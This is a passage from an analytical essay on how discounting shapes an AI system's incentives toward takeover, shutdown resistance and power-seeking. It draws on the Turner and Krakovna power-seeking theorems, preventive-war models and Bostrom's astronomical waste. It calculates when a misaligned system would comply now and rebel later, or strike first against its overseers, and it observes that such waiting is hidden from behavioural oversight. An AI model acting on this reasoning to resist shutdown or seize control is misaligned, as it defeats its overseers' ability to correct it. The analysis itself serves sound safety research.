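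Patience can also lead a system to delay a takeover attempt when its chances are improving. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability 60% today and 90% in twenty steps, and the discount factor is again 0.99. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step and no cost, an attempt today is worth 59r, permanent compliance 50r, and waiting twenty steps before trying 76r, so the system should comply for now and rebel later. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per step, the system should act today, because it will probably not last the twenty steps and waiting is worth only 17r. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the 1% risk, it does best never to try. During those twenty steps, overseers who saw only behaviour could not distinguish the patient system that is waiting from the impatient one that will never try.

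### The power-seeking theorems

Saklakov's system has a particular reward and way of escaping shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents with very different goals would tend to avoid shutdown. They studied optimal agents that move between a finite number of situations, called states, each with its own reward. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions.

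Their claims are about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. Any reward function has a set of variants, made by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these variants favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean a bare majority or even a tie.

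Having more options gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if it can reach them before discounting makes their value negligible. In a small example, an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or walk down a corridor that leads, one step later, to three rooms and settle in the one it likes best. Each of the five states, including shutdown, has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0 compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it picks each half the time. An agent with a discount factor of 1 compares the shutdown state with the best of the three rooms, so it avoids shutdown three times in four. For a discount factor γ between these extremes, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 0.5 + 0.25γ. If the corridor is ten steps long, the probability is 0.5 + 0.25γ¹⁰, which is about 59% for a discount factor of 0.9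 and barely above 50% for a discount factor of 0.5.

Turner and colleagues prove some results for every discount factor, but these require a strict symmetry, which the authors describe as hard to satisfy. The futures open to the agent after one action must contain a step-for-step copy of the futures open to it after the other. The corridor breaks this symmetry because the agent reaches the rooms a step later than it could have reached the shutdown state.

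"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its main results on shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of exactly 1. Such an agent is indifferent to how long it takes to reach a state, so only the states where it can end up matter. Under most reward functions, it then does better by avoiding any given terminal state if it could settle elsewhere. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the agent tends to avoid the ghosts even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score, because the "game over" screen is a single state and staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

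They prove less for discount factors slightly below 1. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more power at 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. But the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more reward functions. In one small environment in their appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. They leave the link between what is optimal at 1 and what is optimal just below it to future work. Their best-known claim, that agents with discount factors near 1 would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", is explicitly a conjecture.

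An impatient agent may still seek power, but of a different kind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which the action that leads to the most power changes with the discount factor. When the factor is near 0, that action is the one leading to the state with the most immediate successors. When it is near 1, a different action gives the agent more power, and staying where it is gives it the most. By analogy, an impatient agent might value cash in hand above a factory that will take ten years to build. It could still come into conflict with people over whatever it can use straight away.

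Saklakov cites these theorems for the claim that a misaligned system will avoid or prevent shutdown under "almost all" reward functions. This overstates the theorems, whose results hold for a majority of the shuffled versions of a reward function and, for shutdown, mainly at a discount factor of 1. The claim also conflicts with his own threshold, below which a system with an ordinary reward function complies with shutdown.

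### Trained agents and the case against counting goals

Because training does not pick a reward function at random, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. There are usually many such goals. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a game level may have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level, and it would have behaved the same in training either way. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random and then faces a choice about shutdown in a situation unlike any it has seen.

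Their argument works by swapping rewards. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to certain other states. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states makes survival optimal. The new goal still fits the training record, because training never included either state. If n states can play this role, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour survival, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

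A state can play this role only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1, which sets a threshold for the discount factor. If the agent can reach the state in one step and stay there, any discount factor above 0 is enough. If the state is ten steps away, the discount factor must exceed about 0.82, and if it is a hundred steps away, about 0.97. Lowering the discount factor rules out distant states before nearby ones, so it weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown but doesn't eliminate it.

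These thresholds are lower than Saklakov's because the agent in this model gives up nothing to avoid shutdown; it simply chooses another action. The theorem is therefore about which option a trained agent would prefer, not how much it would sacrifice to get it. Krakovna and Kramar also list the strong assumptions they need, including that training gives the agent a goal at all and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

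Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results of this type cannot support fears of an AI catastrophe. One of his objections is that showing an agent would resist shutdown or keep its options open falls well short of showing that it would pursue its goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He makes a comparison with people, few of whom rob banks even though they want money for many purposes.

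Another of his objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then solve the problem by adding Dreamland to every system, unless a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being shut down. In that case, the number of states available after each choice is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

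Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would have done if those values were shuffled. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her does not have that preference merely by luck. Similarly, a system that learned its values from reasonable training might have been unlikely to acquire the shuffled ones.

This last objection most weakens Krakovna and Kramar's argument, which requires the agent's goal to be a random draw from those that fit its training. It weakens Saklakov's calculation less, because that starts from a system that already values only its own stream of reward. The calculation shows how the discount factor would affect such a system's choice, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

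Thorstad also mentions in a footnote that the shutdown passage he discusses rests on a result that assumes no discounting. He does not pursue this because his objections do not depend on it, but it is a real gap in the argument for an agent that discounts. In the corridor example, the tendency to survive shrinks from three in four towards one in two as the discount factor falls or the corridor gets longer.

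### Rivals that grow stronger

Overseers with an off switch are a danger to the AI system from the start, whereas a rival may be harmless today and dangerous in thirty years. Political scientists have long asked when it makes sense to attack such a rival early. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some settlement should leave both better off. One of his explanations is that neither side can commit to keeping the settlement.

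*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how an expected shift in power can lead to preventive war. One side is strong now but will soon be weaker than its rival. To keep the peace, the rival must promise it at least as much as it could win by force today. Once the rival is stronger, it will want to break that promise, and it will do so if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The side that is strong now foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

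A simple version shows where the discount factor comes in:

1. Two sides divide a fixed income every year, and the winner of a war takes all of it forever. The declining side would win a war this year with probability w, and a war next year with a lower probability v.
2. If war costs nothing, fighting now is worth w/(1 − γ) years of income to the declining side.
3. If it keeps the peace, the rival can offer at most the whole of this year's income. After that, the declining side can count only on what it could win by force, so peace is worth at most 1 + γv/(1 − γ).
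4. Fighting is better when γ > (1 − w)/(1 − v). This is the rival's chance of winning today divided by its chance next year.

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will drop from 80% to 30% within a year. It should attack if its annual discount factor is above 0.29, which means a half-life of more than about seven months. If the same decline takes fifty years, at one percentage point a year, the threshold in the first year is 0.95, a half-life of about 14 years. The threshold rises as the decline goes on, so an agent that isn't patient enough to attack at the beginning never will be. If a war would also cost ten years of income, the half-life needed at the beginning is about 30 years.

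Discounting makes an agent more tolerant of a rival that grows slowly, because the agent would have to give up something now to prevent a distant loss that barely matters to it. It does little to restrain the agent when power is about to shift suddenly.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) recount Powell's argument that a first-strike advantage is equivalent to a large and rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't strike first gives the advantage to its opponent. If the opponent's first strike would be decisive, v is zero and the threshold is 1 − w. An agent with an even chance of winning would then attack at any discount factor above 0.5. An off switch gives humans this kind of first strike. The agent's decision then depends less on how quickly either side's abilities are growing than on whether it expects someone to press the switch soon.

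The side that is growing stronger has the opposite incentive. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will not start wars, since they gain by waiting. Monteiro and Debs regard this as a problem for the models, because Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. An AI system that is gaining on its overseers would be the rising side, like the one above that did best to wait twenty steps. A system that its developer is about to replace with a better one would be in decline. In the simple version, a long half-life makes the declining system more likely to attack now and makes a long wait more worthwhile for the rising system.

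Most applications of this theory to AI concern governments. For example, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to explain why one state might attack another that is close to building a superintelligent system. Saklakov's game is closer to a conflict between AI and humans. The humans choose whether to trust the system or shut it down pre-emptively, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the system would lose by taking control, trust and cooperation can last. If it would gain or break even, he argues, the humans should expect betrayal and act first, and no peaceful outcome is stable.

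The discount factor enters this game only through the value of takeover, so a system below the threshold can live in peace with people who know its values. Saklakov assumes that each side understands the other's incentives, but overseers who overestimate a system's patience might prepare to shut it down. That would raise p and might make takeover worthwhile for a system that would otherwise have complied. Saklakov holds p fixed, although he recognises that the expectation of an attack would in effect raise it. His game also leaves out growth in the system's power, which is the central feature of preventive war.

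Discounting also limits what humans can offer in return for cooperation. An agent that discounts with a half-life of one year gives a reward due in ten years about a thousandth of its full weight. Regular payments would work better, and they would also suit an agent that doubts whether humans will keep their promises.

### Whether humans become the target

A discounting agent gives humans a larger share of its concern because they are a near threat, but it also has less reason to care about its own survival. Both effects can be seen by comparing two threats to a system that earns reward at a steady rate. Its overseers might shut it down, with a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, and a natural disaster will destroy it in exactly a hundred years. The table shows how many years of reward the system would give up to remove each threat if that threat were the only one.

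| Half-life | Removing the risk of shutdown | Preventing the disaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 85 years of reward | 72 years of reward | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 1.8 years of reward | 5 days of reward | 129 |
| 1 year | 7.5 days of reward | about 10⁻³⁰ years of reward | about 2 × 10²⁸ |

As the half-life gets shorter, the overseers account for a growing share of the system's concern for its own safety, until the disaster counts for almost nothing by comparison. Discounting therefore increases the system's relative concern about the near-term threat, but the amount of reward it would give up to be rid of the overseers falls from 85 years' worth to about a week's worth. Overthrowing human control would probably mean sacrificing more than that, so the system with the shortest half-life is the least likely to attempt it, even though shutdown is the only threat it takes seriously. Shutdown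 could come at any moment, which puts it within almost any agent's response window, but an agent has no reason to resist if doing so would sacrifice more reward than it would protect.

Heavy discounting protects least against shutdown resistance when a system can resist without interrupting its work, by ignoring a command or copying itself elsewhere. The system then still has a small reason to resist. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, permanent safety from shutdown is worth 2% of one step's reward, so an expected penalty slightly larger than that would deter the system. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would have to be worth about fifty steps of reward. This difference is a large part of the appeal of deliberately giving AI systems short horizons.

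## Populations distant in time and in space

If an agent that discounts the future cares about other people, the weight it gives each person depends on when they live. Suppose engineers bury toxic waste in a store that will leak in 1,500 years and kill a million people. An agent that discounts at 1% a year divides the weight of each death by about three million, so the million deaths count as about a third of one death today. If sealing the store properly were certain to kill one builder today, the agent would leave it unsealed.

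| Discounting | A million people in 1,500 years count as | Delay at which 8 billion people count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 223,000 people | 22,800 years |
| 1% a year | 0.33 of a person | 2,290 years |
| Half-life of 10 years (about 7% a year) | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of a person | 329 years |

The size of a population has little effect on how long discounting takes to reduce its weight to that of one person, just as the size of a loss had little effect on the response window. With a ten-year half-life, 8 billion people would count as one person after 329 years, and 16 billion after 339.

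An agent with this half-life also values people in the far future unequally, counting one person alive in 3526 as much as two people alive in 3536.

### Distance as delay

A discount function depends on delay, not on distance. An agent on Earth can send a message anywhere on the planet in a fraction of a second, so a half-life measured in years gives it no reason to prefer its neighbours. Hardly anyone has defended discounting for distance itself. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that no one thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard". Parfit thought that discounting for time was just as hard to justify.

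An agent that discounts for time in effect also discounts for distance, because its effects cannot travel faster than light. Its actions cannot affect a civilisation 1,000 light-years away for at least 1,000 years. With a ten-year half-life, those effects have at most 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the weight of immediate ones. Each light-year of distance reduces the weight by at least 6.7%, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ percent per yard. This step from delay to distance is an inference from the discount function and the speed of light, not a published result. On Earth the effect is negligible unless the half-life is extremely short. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a system with a one-minute half-life would give the effects of its messages there a weight between about one eighth and one four-millionth.

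If the agent cares only about rewards that it receives itself, it also has to wait for the consequences to travel back to it. The round trip takes 2,000 years, which reduces the weight to about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

An agent that discounts time but not space gives full weight to people living 1,000 light-years away today. It can't do anything for them, so their welfare is the same under every plan and doesn't affect which one it chooses. This causes a problem only if there are infinitely many such people, which Bostrom thinks recent cosmology makes likely. The total value of the world is then infinite or undefined even with time discounting, because infinitely many people are alive now. Bostrom points out that discounting could prevent this only if it applied to space as well as time.

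The agent could instead count only what its own actions change. Current physics suggests that these changes are finite, but Bostrom objects that a reasonable agent should give some probability to the physics being wrong and its actions affecting infinitely many people.

### Goetz's expanding civilisation

Phil Goetz (2011) argued that the people and resources a civilisation gains by spreading across the galaxy can't make up for the discounting. In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, he concluded that an agent with ordinary geometric discounting "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet".

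He made the expansion as favourable as he could:

1. A civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy, spreads at the speed of light and immediately makes the best possible use of every star it reaches.
2. The galaxy is a flat disc 100,000 light-years across with 100 billion stars, which thin out steadily towards the edge. After t years the civilisation has about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars.
3. Its utility each year is proportional to the number of stars. Goetz drops the subtracted term, which makes the later years count for more than they should.
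4. The weight of a year halves every ten years. Goetz takes this from the average return on investment, which doubles money in about that time.
5. The discounted utility of year t is therefore 120t² × 2^(−t/10), and the sum over all time is 240/a³, where a is ln 2/10. This comes to about 720,667.

At first, the number of stars grows faster than the weight shrinks. Between year 10 and year 20, the number of stars quadruples while the weight halves, so the discounted utility doubles. Between year 100 and year 110, the number of stars rises by only 21% while the weight halves again, so the discounted utility falls. From then on, discounting outweighs growth by an increasing margin, as it eventually would for any expansion that follows a power of time, including expansion in three or more dimensions.

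Goetz mistakenly reported that the first ten years contain 96.7% of the total value and all later years 3.3%. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly recalculated the sum and found that the first ten years contribute 24,008 of the 720,667, or 3.3%. Goetz's figures were 5,805 for the first decade and 6,006 for all time. Both omit the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the ratio, but 5,805 is the value after the tenth year. He seems to have evaluated the integral at year ten without subtracting its value at year zero.

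Goetz defended his answer with a sanity check, saying that if the weight halves every ten years, about half of the value should come in the first ten. That is true of a steady income, but this civilisation has almost nothing at the start. Its discounted utility peaks around year 29. Half of the total has arrived by year 39, and 99% by about year 121.

Goetz also considered a civilisation whose minds run a hundred times faster than ours and discount by their own sense of time. For them, value halves every tenth of a calendar year, so the first ten years cover a hundred half-lives. He correctly calculated that all but about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value falls in those ten years.

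### What survives the correction

Goetz's claim about the far future still holds. With the ten-year half-life, everything after the first thousand years also contributes about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total. If the civilisation were certain to die out in a thousand years, the agent would give up almost nothing today to prevent it.

His claim that the agent has no reason to leave its planet does not follow. An agent that stays at one star forever gets a discounted total of 14.4 in the same units, while one that expands gets 720,667, about 50,000 times as much. Another commenter, CuSithBell, asked whether an agent with the same utility function would do better by expanding. Goetz answered that expansion takes effort that could go elsewhere, but in his model almost nothing the agent could do at home would be worth as much.

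Goetz's conclusion partly holds at realistic speeds. There are roughly four stars per thousand cubic light-years near the Sun, and a civilisation starting there would spread in three dimensions, at least until it had crossed the thickness of the galactic disc. Goetz did not extend his model in this way, but doing so gives light-speed expansion a discounted total of about 4,400, still 300 times the value of staying at home. The total is now proportional to the cube of the speed, however. At a tenth of the speed of light it is about 4.4, less than a third of what the home star provides, and at a hundredth it is 0.004. An agent with a ten-year half-life would therefore have a strong incentive to colonise nearby stars if it could travel at close to the speed of light, but very little if it had to go slowly.

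All the dates scale with the half-life. In three dimensions, 99% of the value arrives within 14.5 half-lives, which is 145 years for this agent and 14.5 million years for one with a half-life of a million years. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, combines cubic growth from space settlement with an exponential discount to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. His discount comes from the chance that some later event will wipe out the effect of what we do now, and involves no pure time preference. He agrees that any constant positive rate must "eventually" beat cubic growth, but this can take a long time. His example is proton decay, which may destroy matter with a half-life of 10³⁰ years or more. This would discount every long-term project, but far too little to affect a choice about the next billion years.

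Goetz's argument is therefore a good one for agents that discount with a half-life of decades. It gives no reason to think that discounting agents in general will ignore the next million years, and it fails under hyperbolic discounting, where the discounted value of each year of the same expansion would keep rising.

### Growth that outruns the discount rate

Goetz conceded a possible exception to his argument, which he credited to Carl Shulman. Some loophole in physics might allow exponential growth, for example by giving access to other universes, or knowledge might keep increasing the value of each star exponentially. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked how confident anyone could be that this was impossible, since someone who is 99% sure should still give 1% of the full weight to what happens if they are wrong.

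A probability of a hundredth, or much less, is enough to change the answer. Suppose an agent with a ten-year half-life gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a future where value doubles every five years without end. Growth outpaces discounting, so the discounted value of each year in that future doubles every ten years. After about 300 years this has cancelled the factor of a billion, and each later year adds more to the expected total than the present year does. The sum over all years is infinite. A lower discount rate or a smaller probability would only change the date at which later years start to outweigh the present one. Bostrom points out that for any fixed discount factor we can describe a world whose values grow faster. The only way he finds to avoid the problem by discounting is to use a rate that becomes infinite at some distance, beyond which nothing would matter.

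If every plan leaves some chance of endless growth, every plan has infinite expected value, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them, even to protect the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, list exponential pure time discounting as one way to avoid this problem, but note that it gives much less support to longtermism. Discounting works only if value doesn't grow too fast.

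The objection does not require endless growth. An agent might give a one-in-a-million chance to value doubling every five years for a thousand years and then stopping. Starting from a single star, this possibility adds about 2 × 10²⁵ to the expected total, far more than Goetz's 720,667. The civilisation would have to become about 10⁶⁰ times as valuable as it was at the start, and Goetz expected any such growth to run into physical limits "pretty soon". But an agent that takes one-in-a-million chances at face value still has to count this possibility.

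The objection applies to an agent that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and puts no limit on the sum. A ceiling on utility removes the problem, so reinforcement learning systems whose rewards stay within fixed limits are unaffected. Even for an agent without a ceiling, Tarsney gives a reason to expect total welfare to grow more slowly. Economists often assume that consumption grows exponentially, but their usual assumptions also put an upper limit on each person's welfare, so in the long run total welfare grows only as fast as the population.

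If a designer extends a geometric discount function to the past, events before the present get weights above 1, and these weights grow without limit the further back the events are. DanielLC, a commenter in the thread, calculated that with a half-life of 1,000 years, giving one person an extra year of life at the beginning of the universe would count as about 10^4,154,213 years of life today. An agent that gave time travel any realistic probability would then work on little besides time travel. Goetz suggested discounting for distance from the present in both directions. A designer could also leave out the past, but would have to do so explicitly.

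### Suspension and the agent's own clock

Goetz's fast-thinking civilisation discounts by subjective time, the time its members experience. Shulman noticed that an agent that discounts this way could put itself into digital storage, let probes or the rest of society colonise the galaxy, and wake up when the work was finished. No subjective time would have passed for the agent, so it would not discount the outcome for the delay.

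Goetz's model shows how much the agent could gain by sleeping, though neither he nor Shulman did this calculation. An agent with a subjective half-life of ten years that sleeps through the first thousand years of the expansion wakes up with about 118 million stars. The discounted value of its future is about 2,500 times what it would have been had it stayed awake. Sleeping longer increases the gain until the galaxy starts to fill up or something goes wrong. If the sleeper had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year, its best plan would be to sleep for about 2,000 years, even though it would have only one chance in seven of waking up.

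Fast travel has a similar effect, because clocks on a moving ship run slow. At 99% of the speed of light, a journey of 1,000 light-years takes about 1,010 years by clocks on Earth but only 142 by clocks on board. An agent on the ship would give its arrival a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ if it discounted by its own clock, but less than 10⁻³⁰ if it used clocks on Earth. The light-speed argument above therefore assumes that the agent measures delay by a clock that does not travel with it.

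Suspension is a serious problem for any designer who wants to limit an agent's concern to the near future. A heavy discount per unit of subjective time, or per step of computation, gives the agent an incentive to suspend itself until later rewards are available. It then has reason to build things that will last while it is suspended and to make sure nobody can interfere with it before it resumes. Discounting by calendar date removes this incentive, because rewards lose weight at the same rate whether or not the agent is suspended.

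### Bounded concern

Shulman said that he wouldn't want to sleep through the colonisation of the galaxy, and took this as evidence that discounting misdescribes what people care about. In the discussion under *Rationalists don't care about the future*, he wrote that if happy people were going to live in distant galaxies and never interact with him, he wouldn't mind whether they lived in five years or in a billion. He also did not care about them "additively and unboundedly", so a trillion such people did not matter to him a thousand times as much as a billion.

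Discounting and bounded concern can both stop an enormous future population from dominating every decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with bounded concern values a population of N people at N/(N + K), with K set at 10 billion. A population of 10 billion then has half of the greatest possible value, a trillion has 99%, and two trillion has 99.5%. Moving any of these populations 900 years later doesn't change its value. For an agent that discounts geometrically with a ten-year half-life, doubling the population doubles its value, while moving it 900 years later divides its value by about 10²⁷. We could therefore tell the two agents apart by separately varying the date of a benefit and the number of people who receive it.

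If 8 billion people are alive and a disaster would kill them all in a thousand years, the agent with bounded concern counts this as a loss of 44% of the greatest possible value. The geometric agent counts it as less than a billionth of a billionth of one death. Other forum members described their own concern in ways that fit bounded concern better than discounting. Alex Mennen wrote that he cared about strangers equally at every date and discounted only for himself and people he knew. This suggested to him that he was really discounting for weaker association rather than time.

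Bounded concern has a disadvantage that discounting doesn't. If a trillion people already live elsewhere, the agent in the example counts the loss of 8 billion as only about 0.008% of the greatest possible value, even if the disaster is due next week. It would still prefer to prevent the disaster, but it would give up much less of what else it values to do so.

Goetz defended geometric discounting by arguing that every other way of discounting is inconsistent, because an agent that uses one may change its mind merely because time has passed. But bounded concern, as Shulman described it, does not depend on dates. An agent that assigned one fixed value to each complete history of the world would have no reason to reverse its plans as time passed. In the same thread, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more bluntly that a rational agent can care about anything it likes. That seems right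 about rationality, but it leaves open what kind of concern a designer should build.

### An agent that does not discount

An agent without discounting or any limit on its concern has the opposite problem, because almost everything that matters to it is far away. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates what humanity loses by waiting to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He counts about 10¹³ stars and supposes that 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, humanity loses more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

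Bostrom argues that we should put safety ahead of speed in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are likely to change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, whereas a catastrophe that prevented settlement would eliminate all of its value. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

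Discounting reverses this preference. Suppose we count only the value of the settled future and treat it as a steady stream that lasts indefinitely. A measure that makes this future 1% more likely is then worth a delay of up to ln(1.01)/r, where r is the discount rate. With a discounting half-life of ten years, this is 52 days, so the agent would reject such a measure if it delayed settlement by two months. The discount rate canceled when two actions affected the same dates, but it doesn't cancel here because a delay moves the whole stream.

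Bostrom says that his conclusion about astronomical waste could accommodate "some degree" of time discounting. For the trade-off between safety and delay, the same formula shows how little. Ten million years of delay would be acceptable only with a half-life of about 700 million years or more. (Bostrom does not make this calculation. It also leaves out people already alive, and an impatient agent that cared about them would still have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe in the near future.)

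An agent that does not discount the future would also take distant rivals seriously. If another civilisation might claim 1% of the supercluster a billion years from now, the loss would be about 10²¹ people at any one time, by Bostrom's figures. The agent could have reason to start preparing today, because a slightly earlier start might decide who reaches those stars first. An agent that halves the weight of outcomes for every ten years of delay would give the contest a weight with about 30 million zeros after the decimal point.

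This patience could be dangerous for people alive now. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second loses 8 billion potential lives, so an agent that only added up lives would accept the death of everyone on Earth in return for starting one second earlier, if it could still carry out the settlement without them. Goetz noted the same danger in an addition to his post, writing that an AI indifferent to the future might neglect space, but at least "it won't kill 90% of the people on earth" for threatening its plans during a dangerous transition. Neither a ten-year half-life nor an unlimited sum works well for someone who wants an AI system to prevent disasters in 2100 without sacrificing people alive now for those in the year one billion.

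### Distant superintelligences

Distance protects a far-off civilisation from interference by a time-discounting agent much better than it protects the agent from interference by that civilisation. The speed of light limits how soon the agent can affect the civilisation, but the civilisation may have acted long ago. A fleet travelling at nearly the speed of light from a star 1,000 light-years away could arrive tomorrow if it left a little over 1,000 years ago. The agent would give this threat almost full weight because it is near in time.

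A more speculative threat would not need to travel to Earth. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that simulates many copies of AI systems similar to ours. An AI on Earth that knew about this could not be sure that it wasn't one of the copies. If it thought most systems with its experiences were simulated, it might conclude that it probably was too, and that whoever ran the simulation controlled what happened to it next.

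Yudkowsky is particularly worried about systems whose preferences refer to the causes of what they observe. For example, designers might build an AI to do what its programmers want and define the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. In a simulation run by a superintelligence, the superintelligence causes the keystrokes. An AI that believed it was in such a simulation could therefore start serving the superintelligence while following its original instructions exactly.

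Discounting offers little protection against threats from whoever runs a simulation, because a simulated agent would experience any reward or punishment at once. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being in a simulation owned by a superintelligence that will punish it tomorrow unless it gives up some amount c today. If the punishment is ten million times as bad as losing c, the expected loss is 10c and the agent should give in. A discount half-life of ten years reduces the weight of tomorrow's punishment by only 0.02%. If the superintelligence instead threatened, with the same probability, to send a punishment today from 1,000 light-years away, the punishment would have to be more than 10³⁶ times as bad as losing c before the agent should give in. Yudkowsky does not discuss discounting, so this comparison is an inference from his scenario.

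Limits on reward help more. If the simulator can do nothing worse than take away all of the agent's future reward, the agent can lose no more than it would from shutdown. With a ten-year half-life and a steady reward, it would give up a year's reward only if it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above about 7%. Heavier discounting shrinks this possible loss and so makes the agent harder to blackmail, even though it hardly reduces the weight of the next day.

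The agent's choice of clock also affects how heavily it discounts a simulated punishment. Suppose the simulation will run a billion years from now. An agent that asks "What will happen to me next if I am in the simulation?" measures the delay from its own present and finds it very short. Another agent might assume that it is the original on Earth, ask what will happen to its copies, and ignore the punishment because it is a billion years away. The two agents could have the same discount half-life and agree about every physical fact. A designer could get the second result by discounting from a fixed date in the outside world, but only if the agent could know the outside date, and a simulated agent would see whatever date the simulator chose to show it.

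Some people hope to use simulations to protect humanity, because an AI system that had taken over might spare humans in case it was in a simulation that tested whether it would. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007, and notes that it appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Nate Soares argues in a reply to such proposals that decision theory will not save us. If the idea worked at all, it might work even on quite an impatient system. Such a system would give almost no weight to an ordinary promise of a reward in a thousand years, but if it thought it might be in a test, it could expect its reward as soon as the test ended.

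## Hyperbolic discounting and plans that reverse

In the cases so far, agents have neglected the distant future mostly because they discount geometrically. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can care a great deal about a disaster a thousand years away. But its plans may change merely because time passes, and it can keep intending to prevent the disaster until it is too late.

### The long tail

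Suppose a stream of value continues at the same level every year. A geometric agent with a ten-year half-life values the stream at no more than about 14 undiscounted years' worth, however long it lasts. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 a year values the first T years at 10 × ln(1 + 0.1T) undiscounted years' worth, which grows without limit as T increases. For this agent, a stream that never ends therefore outweighs any finite near-term gain or loss.

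The total grows very slowly, though. The first century counts as 24 years' worth, the first thousand years as 46 and the first million as 115. The stream would have to last about 220,000 years to outweigh a near-term stake worth 100 years of it, and about 10⁴⁴ years to outweigh one worth 1,000. The infinite total affects the choice in such cases only if the agent gives some probability to value continuing for ever.

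A designer can make the total finite by raising the denominator to a power β above 1, so that the weight is 1/(1 + kt)^β. The table uses k = 0.1 per year.

| β | Worth of an endless constant stream | Time until half of it has arrived | Time until 99% has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | – | – |
| 1.1 | 100 years | 10,230 years | 10²¹ years |
| 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 990 years |
| 4 | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 36 years |

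If value grows as t², as the number of stars does in Goetz's model of a civilisation spreading across a flat galaxy, the total discounted value is finite only if β is above 3. This is because each year at long delays contributes roughly t^(2−β), and the sum of such terms is finite only if the exponent is below −1. Expansion in three dimensions requires β above 4. Even at β = 4, where the first three years account for half the value of a constant stream, an event a thousand years away keeps a weight of about 10⁻⁸, compared with 8 × 10⁻³¹ for the geometric agent.

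Lattimore and Hutter avoid infinite totals under plain hyperbolic discounting by considering only environments in which expected rewards eventually fade. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) also investigates when a hyperbolic objective is well defined.

The long tail also removes the protection that discounting gave to human overseers. In Saklakov's model, an agent that takes control collects the same reward at every step forever. With plain hyperbolic weights, those rewards are worth an infinite amount, while compliance under a constant risk of shutdown is worth a finite amount, so the agent would accept any finite loss to take over.

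### How a preference reverses

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that gives money t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Seen from Monday, the 16 counts as 8 and the 30 as 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 counts in full and the 30 counts as 15, so the agent takes the 16.

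The agent learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, waiting the extra day cuts the weight by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3. On Tuesday, waiting that same day cuts it by half, from 1 to 1/2. A geometric agent would apply the same proportional cut whenever it made the comparison, so it would never reverse its choice.

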